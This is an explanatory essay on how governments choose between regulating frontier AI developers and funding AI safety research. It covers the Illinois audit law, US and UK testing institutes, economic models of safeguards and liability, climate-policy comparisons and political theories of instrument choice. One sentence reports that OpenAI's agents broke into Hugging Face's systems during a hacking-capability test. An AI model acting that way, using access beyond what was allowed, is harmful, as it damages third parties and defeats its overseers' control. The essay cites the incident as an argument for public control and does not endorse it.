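# Regulating AI safety or funding AI safety research: how governments choose

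## What can a government do about frontier AI safety, and who pays?

A government worried about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has two broad options. It can regulate the handful of companies that make the models by giving them legal duties and penalising those that fail to meet them. Or it can spend public money on safety research and on testing the models itself. Legislatures and ministers in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Australia have all faced this choice, and they have not all made the same one.

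Large American AI developers encounter both government regulation and government funding of safety research. In early July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028 it requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check every year that they have. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls it the first law in the country to require such audits.

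The federal government, by contrast, relies on the same companies to share their models voluntarily. Scientists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, test new models before the public can use them. Taxpayers fund CAISI at about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV. Federal law does not require developers to take part in the testing.

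### The instruments

The Illinois audit is a mandate, a legal duty on developers backed by penalties. Binding regulation is a body of such duties. A standard is a written specification of good practice that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, recently published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models.

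Public research funding covers grants, the budgets of testing institutes and free computing time. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that its Alignment Project would fund 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An adoption subsidy is public money that covers part of a developer's cost of using a safeguard. There seems to be no clear case of one for frontier AI. The nearest thing is an £11 million British fund mentioned in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which supports the invention of new tools for checking AI systems but doesn't pay developers to use them.

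The last option is a voluntary agreement between a developer and a government, with no penalty for breaking it. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the developers may supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can assess the models' underlying capabilities.

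The same precaution can fall under more than one of these headings. Illinois law requires independent audits, and a company that skips one faces a civil penalty. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes a September 2026 accord in which the heads of several AI companies promised President Trump that they would also work with independent auditors. A company that breaks that promise risks the president's disapproval but no legal penalty.

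| Instrument | Who pays | Whom it compels | Legal act it needs | How soon it can start | How easily a successor can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The developer, and perhaps its customers | Developers above a set size | A statute, or a rule under an existing one | Usually a year or more after passage | With difficulty: repeal takes another law |
| Standard | The public body and the firms that help to draft it | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it | None beyond the agency's existing authority | Months | Easily while it is voluntary |
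| Public research funding | Taxpayers | Nobody | A budget vote | As soon as there is money and staff | Easily, at the next budget |
| Adoption subsidy | Taxpayers in part, the developer for the rest | Nobody, though recipients accept conditions | A budget vote and rules for the scheme | Months to a year | Easily, once existing awards run out |
| Voluntary agreement | Each side bears its own costs | Nobody | Signatures | Weeks | Very easily: either side can walk away |

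These speeds are tendencies, and there was a large exception in 2026. A government doesn't have to wait for a new law if an existing one is suitable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, by putting export controls on them.

How easily a measure can be undone is also more complicated than the table shows. CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, under President Biden, and the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. A state mandate is harder to undo, but a federal law can displace it (preemption), and it can also go unenforced. Only the Illinois attorney general may sue under the Illinois law, so an attorney general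 who never sued would leave it without effect, without any vote to repeal it.

The Illinois law requires large developers to pay the auditor's fees and to cover, in proportionate shares, what the state spends on administering the Act. On paper at least, a legislature can regulate frontier AI at almost no cost to its own budget, while a testing institute costs taxpayers money from the start.

### How a standard turns into a duty

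Standards fall between research funding and regulation because they begin as research and can become regulation. Public scientists study how to test a model, and an agency publishes the results as recommended practice, which is voluntary. A legislature can then pass a law that refers to the document and attaches penalties that its drafters had no power to impose.

The Illinois law can make nonbinding guidance enforceable in two ways. First, a developer's published safety plan must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and the state can fine a developer that fails to comply with its own plan. A company that makes a firm commitment in its plan to follow a NIST guideline can therefore be fined for breaking it. Second, and more directly, state officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the Illinois rules, and a developer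 may then choose to follow the federal document instead. If it does, failing to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois law, even if the federal government treats the document only as guidance.

Developers may not be able to use this second route for some time. The federal document would have to include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, and Latham & Watkins tre-ats a federal framework of that kind as something Washington might adopt later. Legislators have still shown interest in accepting other governments' rules. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, which does not appear to have become law, would have accepted a developer's agreement to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act.

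Contracts can have a similar effect. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems at the point of purchase. If the buyer requires a test, a company has to pass it to make the sale, though companies that don't want the sale are unaffected. Drafting standards is therefore more important than it looks, because a legislature that funds a standards office may be starting to regulate, whether or not it intends to.

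### Why companies left alone would buy too little safety

One of economists' two standard reasons for a government to step in is the externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A restaurant that skimps on its wiring keeps the savings, but a fire could also harm the family in the flat upstairs. The Illinois law concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and most of those victims would be strangers to the developer. The classic remedy is to make the decision-maker either take the precaution or bear the cost of the harm, and this is the core of the economic case for mandates.

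The Illinois fines encourage developers to publish, report and keep their word, but they are far too small to make a developer bear the cost of a catastrophe. They are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and they apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the largest possible first fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The Act leaves other legal remedies in place, so victims could still try to sue under ordinary law.

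The other reason is that some safety work is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up, and its maker cannot easily charge them all. Street lighting is one example, and AISI's testing software, Inspect, is another. AISI gives Inspect away, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, now use it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. A private company that built and released such a tool would pay the whole cost while its rivals enjoyed much of the benefit. Companies therefore tend to produce less of this work than society as a whole would want, and public funding can fill the gap.

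As a rough rule, mandates suit externalities and grants suit public goods, but each can also serve the other purpose. Illinois, for example, requires transparency reports, which are a public good because anyone can read them for free. A subsidy can reduce an externality if it makes a safeguard cheap enough for the developer to adopt. Some safety work is also in a developer's own interest, because customers don't want a model that deletes their files. Public money spent on that work may only replace money the company would have spent anyway.

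### Testers without powers

Illinois, California and New York all define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Few companies qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all have testing agreements with CAISI, and Meta also builds large models. Chinese developers are not far behind. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. The leading Western developers are American-owned, including Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, so the models Britain most wants to test belong to foreign companies.

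AISI is a directorate of Britain's science ministry. It can test the models that developers give it, publish findings, build tools, make grants and advise ministers, but it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anybody. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to work with it on new standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called in July for a separate regulator with powers that AISI lacks, including powers to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears.

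The importance of Britain's lack of a testing law became clearer in September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, although The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any general loss of access. A British statute could make testing a condition of selling in Britain. It is less clear that this would have settled the dispute, since a company facing both a British law and a conflicting White House request might have launched its model everywhere except Britain.

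CAISI's legal basis is even weaker, because no statute sets out its duties and neither companies nor other federal agencies are legally obliged to act on its findings. Its tasks, as SSTI summarised them when the centre took its present form in 2025, are to write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and test models under voluntary agreements. The US Department of Commerce also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI seems to have run its own tests days before export controls blocked Mythos and Fable, but by Transformer's account these appear to have had little influence on what happened.

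An office without a statute is also easy to change, because the administration doesn't need a vote in Congress. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By October the centre had a new name, which is now the title of its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The White House was also planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

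### Authorization and appropriation

Congress funds American agencies in two steps, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* for the Congressional Research Service. An authorization sets up an agency or programme, defines what it may do, and often includes a sum that Congress may later provide. That sum is more like a ceiling than a promise, and the authorization itself provides no money. An appropriation is the separate act that lets the agency spend. This means that a bill usually does not give an agency money, although news reports often say it does.

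The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million for CAISI. Even if Congress passed it, the centre would get no extra money until appropriators acted, and they could settle on $10 million again. Appropriations are normally made every year, so the centre would have to persuade them again the next year.

House rules accept a broad grant of authority as sufficient ground for an appropriation, so an office within a larger agency can receive money without a statute of its own, as CAISI does. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* points out that when a statute does impose duties on an agency, those duties persist even if Congress doesn't fund them. A legislature can therefore create a regulator that must enforce a law but lacks the money to do so. Illinois guards against this by charging the developers.

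### Why one instrument comes first

A government can use all of these instruments together, and there are good reasons to. Auditors need tests that work, and someone must be required to act on the results. But the instruments draw on the same scarce resources.

AI safety work is limited partly by a shortage of qualified people. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors under the Illinois law in the short term, because people who understand AI safety often have no auditing experience and auditors know little about AI safety. Public institutes recruit from the same small pool and pay less than the private sector. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire AISI, warn it against overstretching its technical staff and would rather it did not become a research funder.

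Goodwill can also run short. An institute that tests models by invitation needs the companies' cooperation, so its ministers may hesitate to threaten them with penalties in the same year, although the threat could also improve cooperation. Legislative time is limited too, and combining measures in one bill doesn't always save it. The draft Great American AI Act combined funding for CAISI with a requirement that developers have a licensed auditor, and with a preemption clause too broad for most Democrats. That clause all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress, according to Transformer, and its sponsors went back to trying to pass the pieces one by one.

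So governments start with one instrument and leave the others for later, if they adopt them at all. Illinois began by imposing duties on developers. Britain faced many of the same companies and models but began with an institute that has to ask developers to cooperate.

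## Can research funding do the work of regulation?

Public research can replace a law when it makes a safeguard so cheap that developers install it for their own benefit. This is difficult because a developer compares the price of a safeguard with its own losses from an accident, which may be a small fraction of everybody's losses. The developer may therefore not buy a safeguard even when it is well worth the price to society as a whole.

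As a rough rule, mandates suit accidents that harm third parties, and grants suit safety knowledge that rivals can copy for free. Whether one instrument can replace the other depends on the numbers, so a hypothetical example helps.

### A safeguard that nobody buys

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost society $20 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business. For $50 million, the developer could install a safeguard that cuts the chance to 1 percent.

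The safeguard would save the developer an average of $10 million (1 percent of $1 billion), so the developer declines to spend $50 million on it. But it would save society as a whole an average of $200 million (1 percent of $20 billion), so society misses out on a net benefit of $150 million.

| What the government does | Does the developer install the safeguard? | Developer's gain or loss | Cost to taxpayers | Society's gain, before research and enforcement costs |
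|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | None | None | None |
| Requires the safeguard | Yes | Loses $40 million | Enforcement | $150 million |
| Pays $40 million towards it | Yes | Breaks even | $40 million | $150 million |
| Funds research that cuts the price to $20 million | No | None | Research | None |
| Funds the same research and requires the safeguard | Yes | Loses $10 million | Research and enforcement | $180 million |
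| Funds research that cuts the price to $8 million | Yes | Gains $2 million | Research | $192 million |

The mandate and the adoption subsidy benefit society equally but differ in who pays. A mandate works only if breaking it would cost the developer more than $40 million on average. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $80 million. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation wouldn't make this developer comply unless it also feared bad publicity or a lawsuit.

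The government doesn't know how large a subsidy a developer needs. A developer that needs $40 million has an incentive to ask for $50 million, and one that would have bought the safeguard anyway will take the money too. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, describe the same problem with tax credits for energy-saving equipment. They expect the problem to be worse for equipment that many people already buy than for new and expensive equipment, which suggests that adoption subsidies suit novel safeguards best.

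Research can replace a mandate only if it lowers the safeguard's price below $10 million, which is what the safeguard is worth to the developer. The developer will then buy it voluntarily. Cutting the price from $50 million to $20 million is a large technical success, but on its own it doesn't change the developer's decision. It still helps if the government is also willing to subsidize or mandate the safeguard, because it reduces the necessary subsidy from $40 million to $10 million and makes a mandate much less expensive for the developer.

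Now suppose no safeguard exists at any price. A mandate can then only stop or delay the product. The expected harm from release is $400 million (2 percent of $20 billion), so if the model is worth more than that to its users and its maker, a ban leaves society worse off on average. Research is the only way to get the benefits without the danger. Averages may be a poor guide when the worst outcome is an irreversible catastrophe, and many people would accept a ban at a much lower risk than this arithmetic implies.

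### Who would do the research?

The developer could fund research into the cheaper safeguard itself, but it would gain too little to do so. Suppose five developers are in the same position and a $60 million project would cut the price to $8 million for each of them. Each would gain $2 million, or $10 million in total, so they would not fund the project even together, although society would gain $960 million before subtracting the cost of the research. Jaffe and colleagues call clean technology "doubly underprovided by markets" for the same reason: companies have too little incentive to use it or to invent it.

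A mandate creates demand for the research. If all five developers must install the $50 million version, the cheaper one saves each of them $42 million and the group $210 million, which makes the project well worth doing. But no single developer will spend $60 million to save $42 million while its rivals copy the result for free, so the research still needs a public grant or a joint industry project.

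There is some evidence that companies respond like this. Aghion's *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* reports patent data on the car industry from 80 countries. Car makers patented more clean technology and less dirty technology when they faced higher fuel prices, including tax. Making pollution more expensive had in effect led to some research without a research budget.

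Knowledge seems to achieve less without an incentive to act on it. Jaffe and colleagues describe a US Department of Energy programme that gave small and medium-sized companies free energy audits. Engineers recommended projects that appeared to be worth the money, and the companies carried out about half of them. That is a decent result for a cheap programme, but the projects should have been in the companies' own interest. Companies would presumably be less likely to adopt a safeguard that mostly protects strangers.

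Research may also fail. Jaffe and colleagues cite a review of two decades of American energy research in which a few programmes were so valuable that, by the reviewers' estimates, they justified the spending on all the rest. The $60 million project would be worthwhile for society even with a one-in-ten chance of success, since its expected benefit would be a tenth of $960 million, or $96 million. But a government relying on it instead of a mandate would have a nine-in-ten chance of having no safeguard in use.

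### Which companies should a rule cover?

The example has one developer selling one product, but developers often sell access to their models to other companies, which adapt them and sell the result. A rule can cover the developer, the downstream companies, or both, and whether the rule raises safety at all can depend on which of them it covers.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for some use. The safer the final product, the more revenue it earns, and the two companies agree beforehand how to share that revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, where *s* is the safety of the final product, *a* is the part the developer built in and *d* is the developer's share of revenue, the payoffs are:

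- Developer: *ds* − *a*²
- Specialist: (1 − *d*)*s* − (*s* − *a*)²

Suppose the companies split the revenue evenly. With no regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety. The product reaches 0.5 units, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the market already supplied. The developer knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist then pays for all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and the specialist is left with about 0.005. By the same equations, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be without regulation, and the lowest minimums in that range reduce safety by about a quarter.

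Floors on both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without any rules. Each was willing to do more if the other did too, but neither could rely on the other's promise until the law made it binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of their model, whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone lowers safety, and some pair of floors leaves both companies better off.

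The frontier AI laws in Illinois, California and New York impose duties on the developers that train the largest models, so they don't have the structure that backfires. The warning applies more to a government that regulates uses of AI, such as hiring or medical screening, but not the underlying models.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more reassuring result about weak rules. In the model, one AI provider sells access to at least two competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to handle bookings. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers but the provider doesn't. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies then decide how much extra safety training to add and finally compete for customers.

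Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its work makes every agency's chatbot safer but it can recover only part of that value through the fees it negotiates. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay the provider to do more safety work, but they have no way to arrange it.

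Tsoy then compares the remedies. In the model, minimum safety levels backed by audits never reduce safety, whether they apply to the provider or to the agencies. Strict minimums reduce profits, however, and if they are strict enough, the agencies give up on AI or the provider leaves the market. Fines for accidents raise safety and lower profits. Subsidies raise both at the public's expense, although the government could recover part of a subsidy to the provider by taxing the companies that benefit.

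A weak floor backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model but not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler cost function and their treatment of bargaining and competition. The timing of the bargain probably matters a good deal. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two companies fix their shares before either invests, so a developer that skimps keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing and gets a lower fee for a less safe AI model. A government worried about backfiring would therefore want to know how AI companies write their contracts.

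Neither model applies well to a $20 billion disaster. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes perfect enforcement and a technology that doesn't let one company drive the others out of business. In both models, somebody in the supply chain makes money from safety because customers value it or accidents damage a company's reputation, but most victims of a catastrophe would have no dealings with the companies.

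### What climate economists found

Climate policy has the same two problems. A power station doesn't pay for the harm its carbon dioxide does, and a company that invents a better solar panel can't capture all the benefit. Economists have spent decades asking whether governments should charge for emissions, subsidise clean research, or do both.

Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, calculated what different policies for American electricity would cost if each had to meet a modest target, a 4.8 percent cut in emissions, on its own. Their model has a five-year first stage, in which companies can invest in knowledge, and a twenty-year second stage, in which they benefit from cheaper renewable power. The table shows some of the results, with a rough AI equivalent for each policy.

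| Climate policy | Rough AI equivalent | Cost relative to an emissions price | Range when assumptions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on emissions | Making developers pay for the harm they risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emissions performance standard | Mandate | 1.41 | 1.00 to 2.05 |
| Subsidy for renewable output | Adoption subsidy | 2.47 | 1.55 to 4.83 |
| Subsidy for renewable research | Public research funding | 12.49 | 3.49 to 44.46 |

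An emissions price of $7 a ton met the target at a cost to the economy of $240 million a year. Research subsidies cost about $2.9 billion a year and were the most expensive single policy under every set of assumptions that Fischer and Newell tried. Without help from other policies, the subsidies had to make renewables cheap enough to displace fossil fuels. The government paid 88 percent of the cost of research, and research spending rose more than fortyfold. Emissions fell by only 0.4 percent in the first five years, while the research was still under way. As with the $8 million safeguard, research can meet the target on its own, but only if it brings the price down a very long way.

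The best policy combined an emissions price with subsidies. If the government paid half of research costs and gave a small subsidy to early production, the emissions price could fall from $7 to $4.50 a ton and still meet the target. This combination produced a small net gain of $40 million a year, before counting the benefit to the climate. Most of the emissions reduction still came from the price, and the same research subsidy on its own reduced emissions by 1.4 percent.

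*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) also finds that the best policy combines carbon taxes with research subsidies, because taxes alone would have to be set too high. If clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology, the government can eventually withdraw the taxes and subsidies, since companies will by then be improving clean technology on their own. Delaying the policy makes the eventual transition longer, because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime.

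If a government can't get a carbon price through its legislature, Jaffe and colleagues think that research funding is justified as long as its benefits exceed its costs, though they warn that it is an expensive substitute. They add that funding might come first because a government can provide it now. Promising high carbon prices in the future could also encourage research today, but companies may doubt that later governments will keep the promise. An AI developer could have the same doubts about strict safety rules due to start in five years.

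### Where the comparison with climate fails

A regulator can count tons of carbon dioxide, and each ton does about the same harm wherever it comes from. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model this way, so a government can't charge $7 for each unit of catastrophe risk. That removes the cheapest policy in Fischer and Newell's comparison, or at least makes it much cruder. The nearest substitute is to make developers pay after a disaster. In the invented example, raising the developer's share of the loss from $1 billion to $5 billion would be enough, because 1 percent of $5 billion is $50 million, the price of the safeguard. But this only works if the developer would still have $5 billion after the disaster.

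The harm also changes as the technology develops. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, observe that the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages but never used the words "large language model". They draw a similar lesson from nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were investigating dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on light-water reactors, which even then weren't considered the most promising for safety or efficiency. A mandate that names a particular safeguard could likewise commit the AI industry too early to a less promising option. A subsidy could too, since the government influenced reactor design partly through its spending.

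Bryan and Teodoridis would mostly rather hold companies liable after harm occurs, and would restrict AI in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They also argue that competition may partly solve the problem of controlling AI, because companies selling coding assistants want them to do what users ask. This argument has some merit, but society needs more control over AI than customers pay for. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking abilities.

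Fischer and Newell studied small improvements to technologies that already worked, and they say that research probably matters more where deep cuts in emissions depend on a breakthrough. Alignment for very capable systems seems closer to the breakthrough case, because there is no working method that only needs to become slightly cheaper, as there was with wind turbines. This makes research funding look better for AI than the cost ratio of 12 to 1 suggests.

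However, emissions build up slowly, so a country that cuts too little in the first five years can make up for it by cutting more later, as happens in the research-only case in Fischer and Newell's model. An AI catastrophe in the first five years could be irreversible, so waiting for research to succeed may be much worse for AI than for climate. The climate results are best taken as support for using both instruments, but the exact costs don't apply to AI.

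### Is time worth more than money?

Among people who worry about superintelligent AI, the choice often takes a more drastic form: should they ask governments for a long pause in AI development, or for much more money for alignment research? One informal model from an online forum tries to compare the two. In its simple version:

*A* = *T* × √*N*

*A* is progress on alignment, *T* is the time left before superintelligence arrives and *N* is the number of trained researchers. A longer version also lets the productivity of alignment work vary with the stage of AI development.

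Doubling the time available for safety research doubles progress, while doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by only 1.41, on the theory that some work can't be sped up by adding people. A pause would also give the field time to train people, so if it doubled both the time and the number of researchers, progress would be 2.83 times as great. Funding alone would have to pay for eight times as many researchers to match that.

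Before costs are counted, this seems to favour a pause. The model's author put worldwide spending on AI safety at up to $0.2 billion a year, so an eightfold increase would bring it to up to $1.6 billion. The author guessed that doubling the time would mean a ten-year delay and cost the big AI companies $5,000 billion, or $500 billion a year. The spending figures date from around 2024 and were rough even then, but the gap is too wide for newer figures to close.

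The exponents, 1 for time and 0.5 (the square root) for researchers, are also guesses, with no data behind them. The table shows the results for other values, assuming that the pause always doubles both the time and the number of researchers, and that twice the money pays for twice as many researchers.

| Exponent on time | Exponent on researchers | Increase in funding that matches the pause | Annual funding |
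|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 times | $0.8 billion |
| 1 | 0.75 | 5 times | $1 billion |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 times | $1.6 billion |
| 1 | 0.25 | 32 times | $6.4 billion |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2,048 times | $410 billion |

The required funding depends heavily on how well researchers can divide up the work. Even so, the pause becomes cheaper only if the exponent on researchers falls to about 0.1. At that level, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 7 percent.

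Doubling research funding may not double the number of researchers. Jaffe and colleagues warn that trained scientists are scarce in the short run, so some of any new money goes into higher salaries instead of more research. They recommend funding training at the same time. If doubling the funding brought in only 41 percent more researchers, matching the pause would take 64 times the funding, or $12.8 billion a year, which is still a small fraction of $500 billion.

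The formula's assumption that developers will use the knowledge measured by *A* is a bigger problem than its exponents. The invented safeguard shows why they might not. The model also provides no way to determine how much progress is enough. If alignment needs thirty years of sequential research, an extra $1.4 billion a year won't deliver it in ten. A pause would give researchers more time, but they may have only today's models to study and might learn less about the systems that worry them most.

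The formula also compares funding with a ten-year pause, the most expensive mandate anyone has proposed. Requiring a $50 million safeguard or an annual audit would cost far less than $5,000 billion. Someone could accept every number in the model and reject the pause, but still want developers to face binding duties.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Leaving aside whether it builds political support for later laws, public money for safety research might achieve less than it appears to, or even do harm, in several ways.

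The simplest problem with research funding is that it may pay for work companies would have done themselves, and the Hugging Face break-in gave them stronger commercial reasons to spend on security. Tsoy's equations include an extreme case of this. The travel agencies aim for a certain level of safety, and as long as the provider's contribution falls short of that level, the agencies cut their own by one unit for every unit the provider adds. A subsidy to the provider then changes who pays for safety without raising the total. But a mild legal minimum on the provider fails in the same way, so this isn't a reason to prefer mandates in general.

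The usual reply is that governments should fund the work that companies have least reason to do. That might mean alignment methods for systems far more capable than today's, or ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI treaty. Public research can also be useful where it overlaps with private research, because a university will usually publish its findings for every developer to use, while a company may keep them to itself. Some of the work also benefits from researchers who have no product to sell, because a company's safety team may feel pressure to improve whichever scores look good at a launch.

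A more worrying objection is that safety research can speed up deployment. The developer in the earlier example has a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. Suppose research produces a cheap safeguard that cuts the risk to 1 percent and the developer, reassured, releases three such models instead of one. The expected harm rises from $400 million to about $600 million. It can also be hard to tell safety research from ordinary product development, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both easier to control and easier to sell.

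The extra models presumably do some good too, so more deployment isn't necessarily a loss. Where it is a loss, the government can fund research that does more than make release easier, such as a better test for dangerous abilities, which can give a developer a reason to hold a model back. The government could also fund the safeguard and limit the number of risky releases, but that limit would be a mandate.

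Some advocates of regulation also argue that good safety research without regulation could leave the most reckless company in front, because developers can choose whether to adopt the results. Suppose researchers discover a new safeguard that costs $50 million. If a cautious developer installs it and a reckless one doesn't, the reckless developer has $50 million more to spend on making its models more capable. More capable models attract investors, and its lead grows.

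The argument depends on the safeguard being expensive compared with what these companies spend, and $50 million may be too little to decide a race between firms of this size. It also assumes that customers won't pay extra for a safer model, although some will. Where the safeguard is expensive and customers don't care, the objection seems to justify a mandate alongside the research, because the reckless developer would then have to spend the $50 million too.

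## What do theories of politics predict about the choice?

The economics of safety mostly favours using mandates and research funding together, but governments tend to start with one and don't always choose it on its merits. Ministers also have to think about who will be grateful, who will be angry and whose budget the money will come from.

Politics can decide between regulation and funding because policies that do equally well for society can differ in who pays. This can be true of a mandate and an adoption subsidy, and Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, finds the same for eight types of environmental policy, including taxes, regulations and legal liability.

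Several theories address which instrument governments choose. They grew out of studies of tariffs, railways and smoke that long predate concern about frontier AI, so their predictions about AI are inferences, and some are shaky.

### Who benefits and who pays

Theodore Lowi, an American political scientist, argued that the type of policy determines the politics, as well as the reverse. He made the argument in *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory* (1964), a review of a book about business and trade policy. Kellow (2015) explains the reasoning in *From Policy Typologies to Policy Feedback*. People's political relationships depend on what they hope to get, which depends on the policy at stake, so each type of policy has its own kind of politics.

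Distributive policy hands out benefits that a government can divide into small pieces, such as harbour works or research grants. Taxpayers barely notice the cost, so hardly anyone organises against it. Regulatory policy imposes requirements or prohibitions on particular people. This creates visible losers, and organised groups form on both sides. Lowi also described redistributive policy, such as income tax, which moves money between broad classes and divides whole parties.

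American tariffs were distributive in 1930 because Congress could give almost every industry the protection it wanted. By 1962 they had become regulatory, and industries fought over them. Lowi imagined how business associations would respond to different types of policy in a single week. They unite over income tax on Monday, split into specialised trade groups over regulation on Tuesday, and hardly exist by Wednesday, when subsidies are on offer.

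Grants for alignment research look distributive. The 60 projects in Britain's Alignment Project benefit dozens of research teams and have no obvious losers, whereas an audit requirement falls on a handful of developers that know what it will cost them. Lowi's theory therefore predicts that research funding will meet little opposition and that mandates will be contested. It also suggests that grants to universities in many districts should win more support than the same sum for one testing institute, because more legislators can show their voters a local benefit.

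The categories are hard to apply, though. *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* describes liking the idea but never being able to decide where to draw the lines, partly because the older agencies seemed to administer several types of policy at once. CAISI would be just as hard to classify, because it offers developers a testing service but also belongs to an agency whose guidelines a state can turn into duties. Kellow adds that politicians have some choice over how to present a policy, and that presenting it as distributive narrows the conflict. The sponsor of an AI safety bill therefore has a good reason to call it a research bill.

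Kellow also finds that Lowi's scheme has no place for regulation of a narrow group on behalf of the general public, such as a frontier AI mandate. James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, added this category in the 1970s and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Wilson asked whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. This matters because a few people with a lot at stake will organise, while many people with a little at stake mostly won't.

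| Wilson's name for the case | Who benefits | Who pays | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | A few | Many | Research grants that taxpayers fund |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Many | A few | Safety audits that large developers pay for |
| Interest-group politics | A few | A few | A rule on whether developers or their business customers pay for accidents |
| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | A small tax on all AI use to pay for emergency planning |

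American peanut policy in the 1980s was a clear example of client politics. According to *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997), quotas and price supports cost each consumer $1.23 a year and earned each peanut farmer $11,100, so farmers had far more reason to defend the programme than consumers had to oppose it.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States passed many pollution and car safety laws that imposed costs on a few companies, though on this logic such mandates should hardly ever pass. Wilson attributed these laws to policy entrepreneurs, meaning legislators or campaigners who speak for people who haven't organised, often with the help of a scandal or an accident. The usual example is Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars. For AI, this implies that mandates will be rarer than grants and will depend more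 on particular people.

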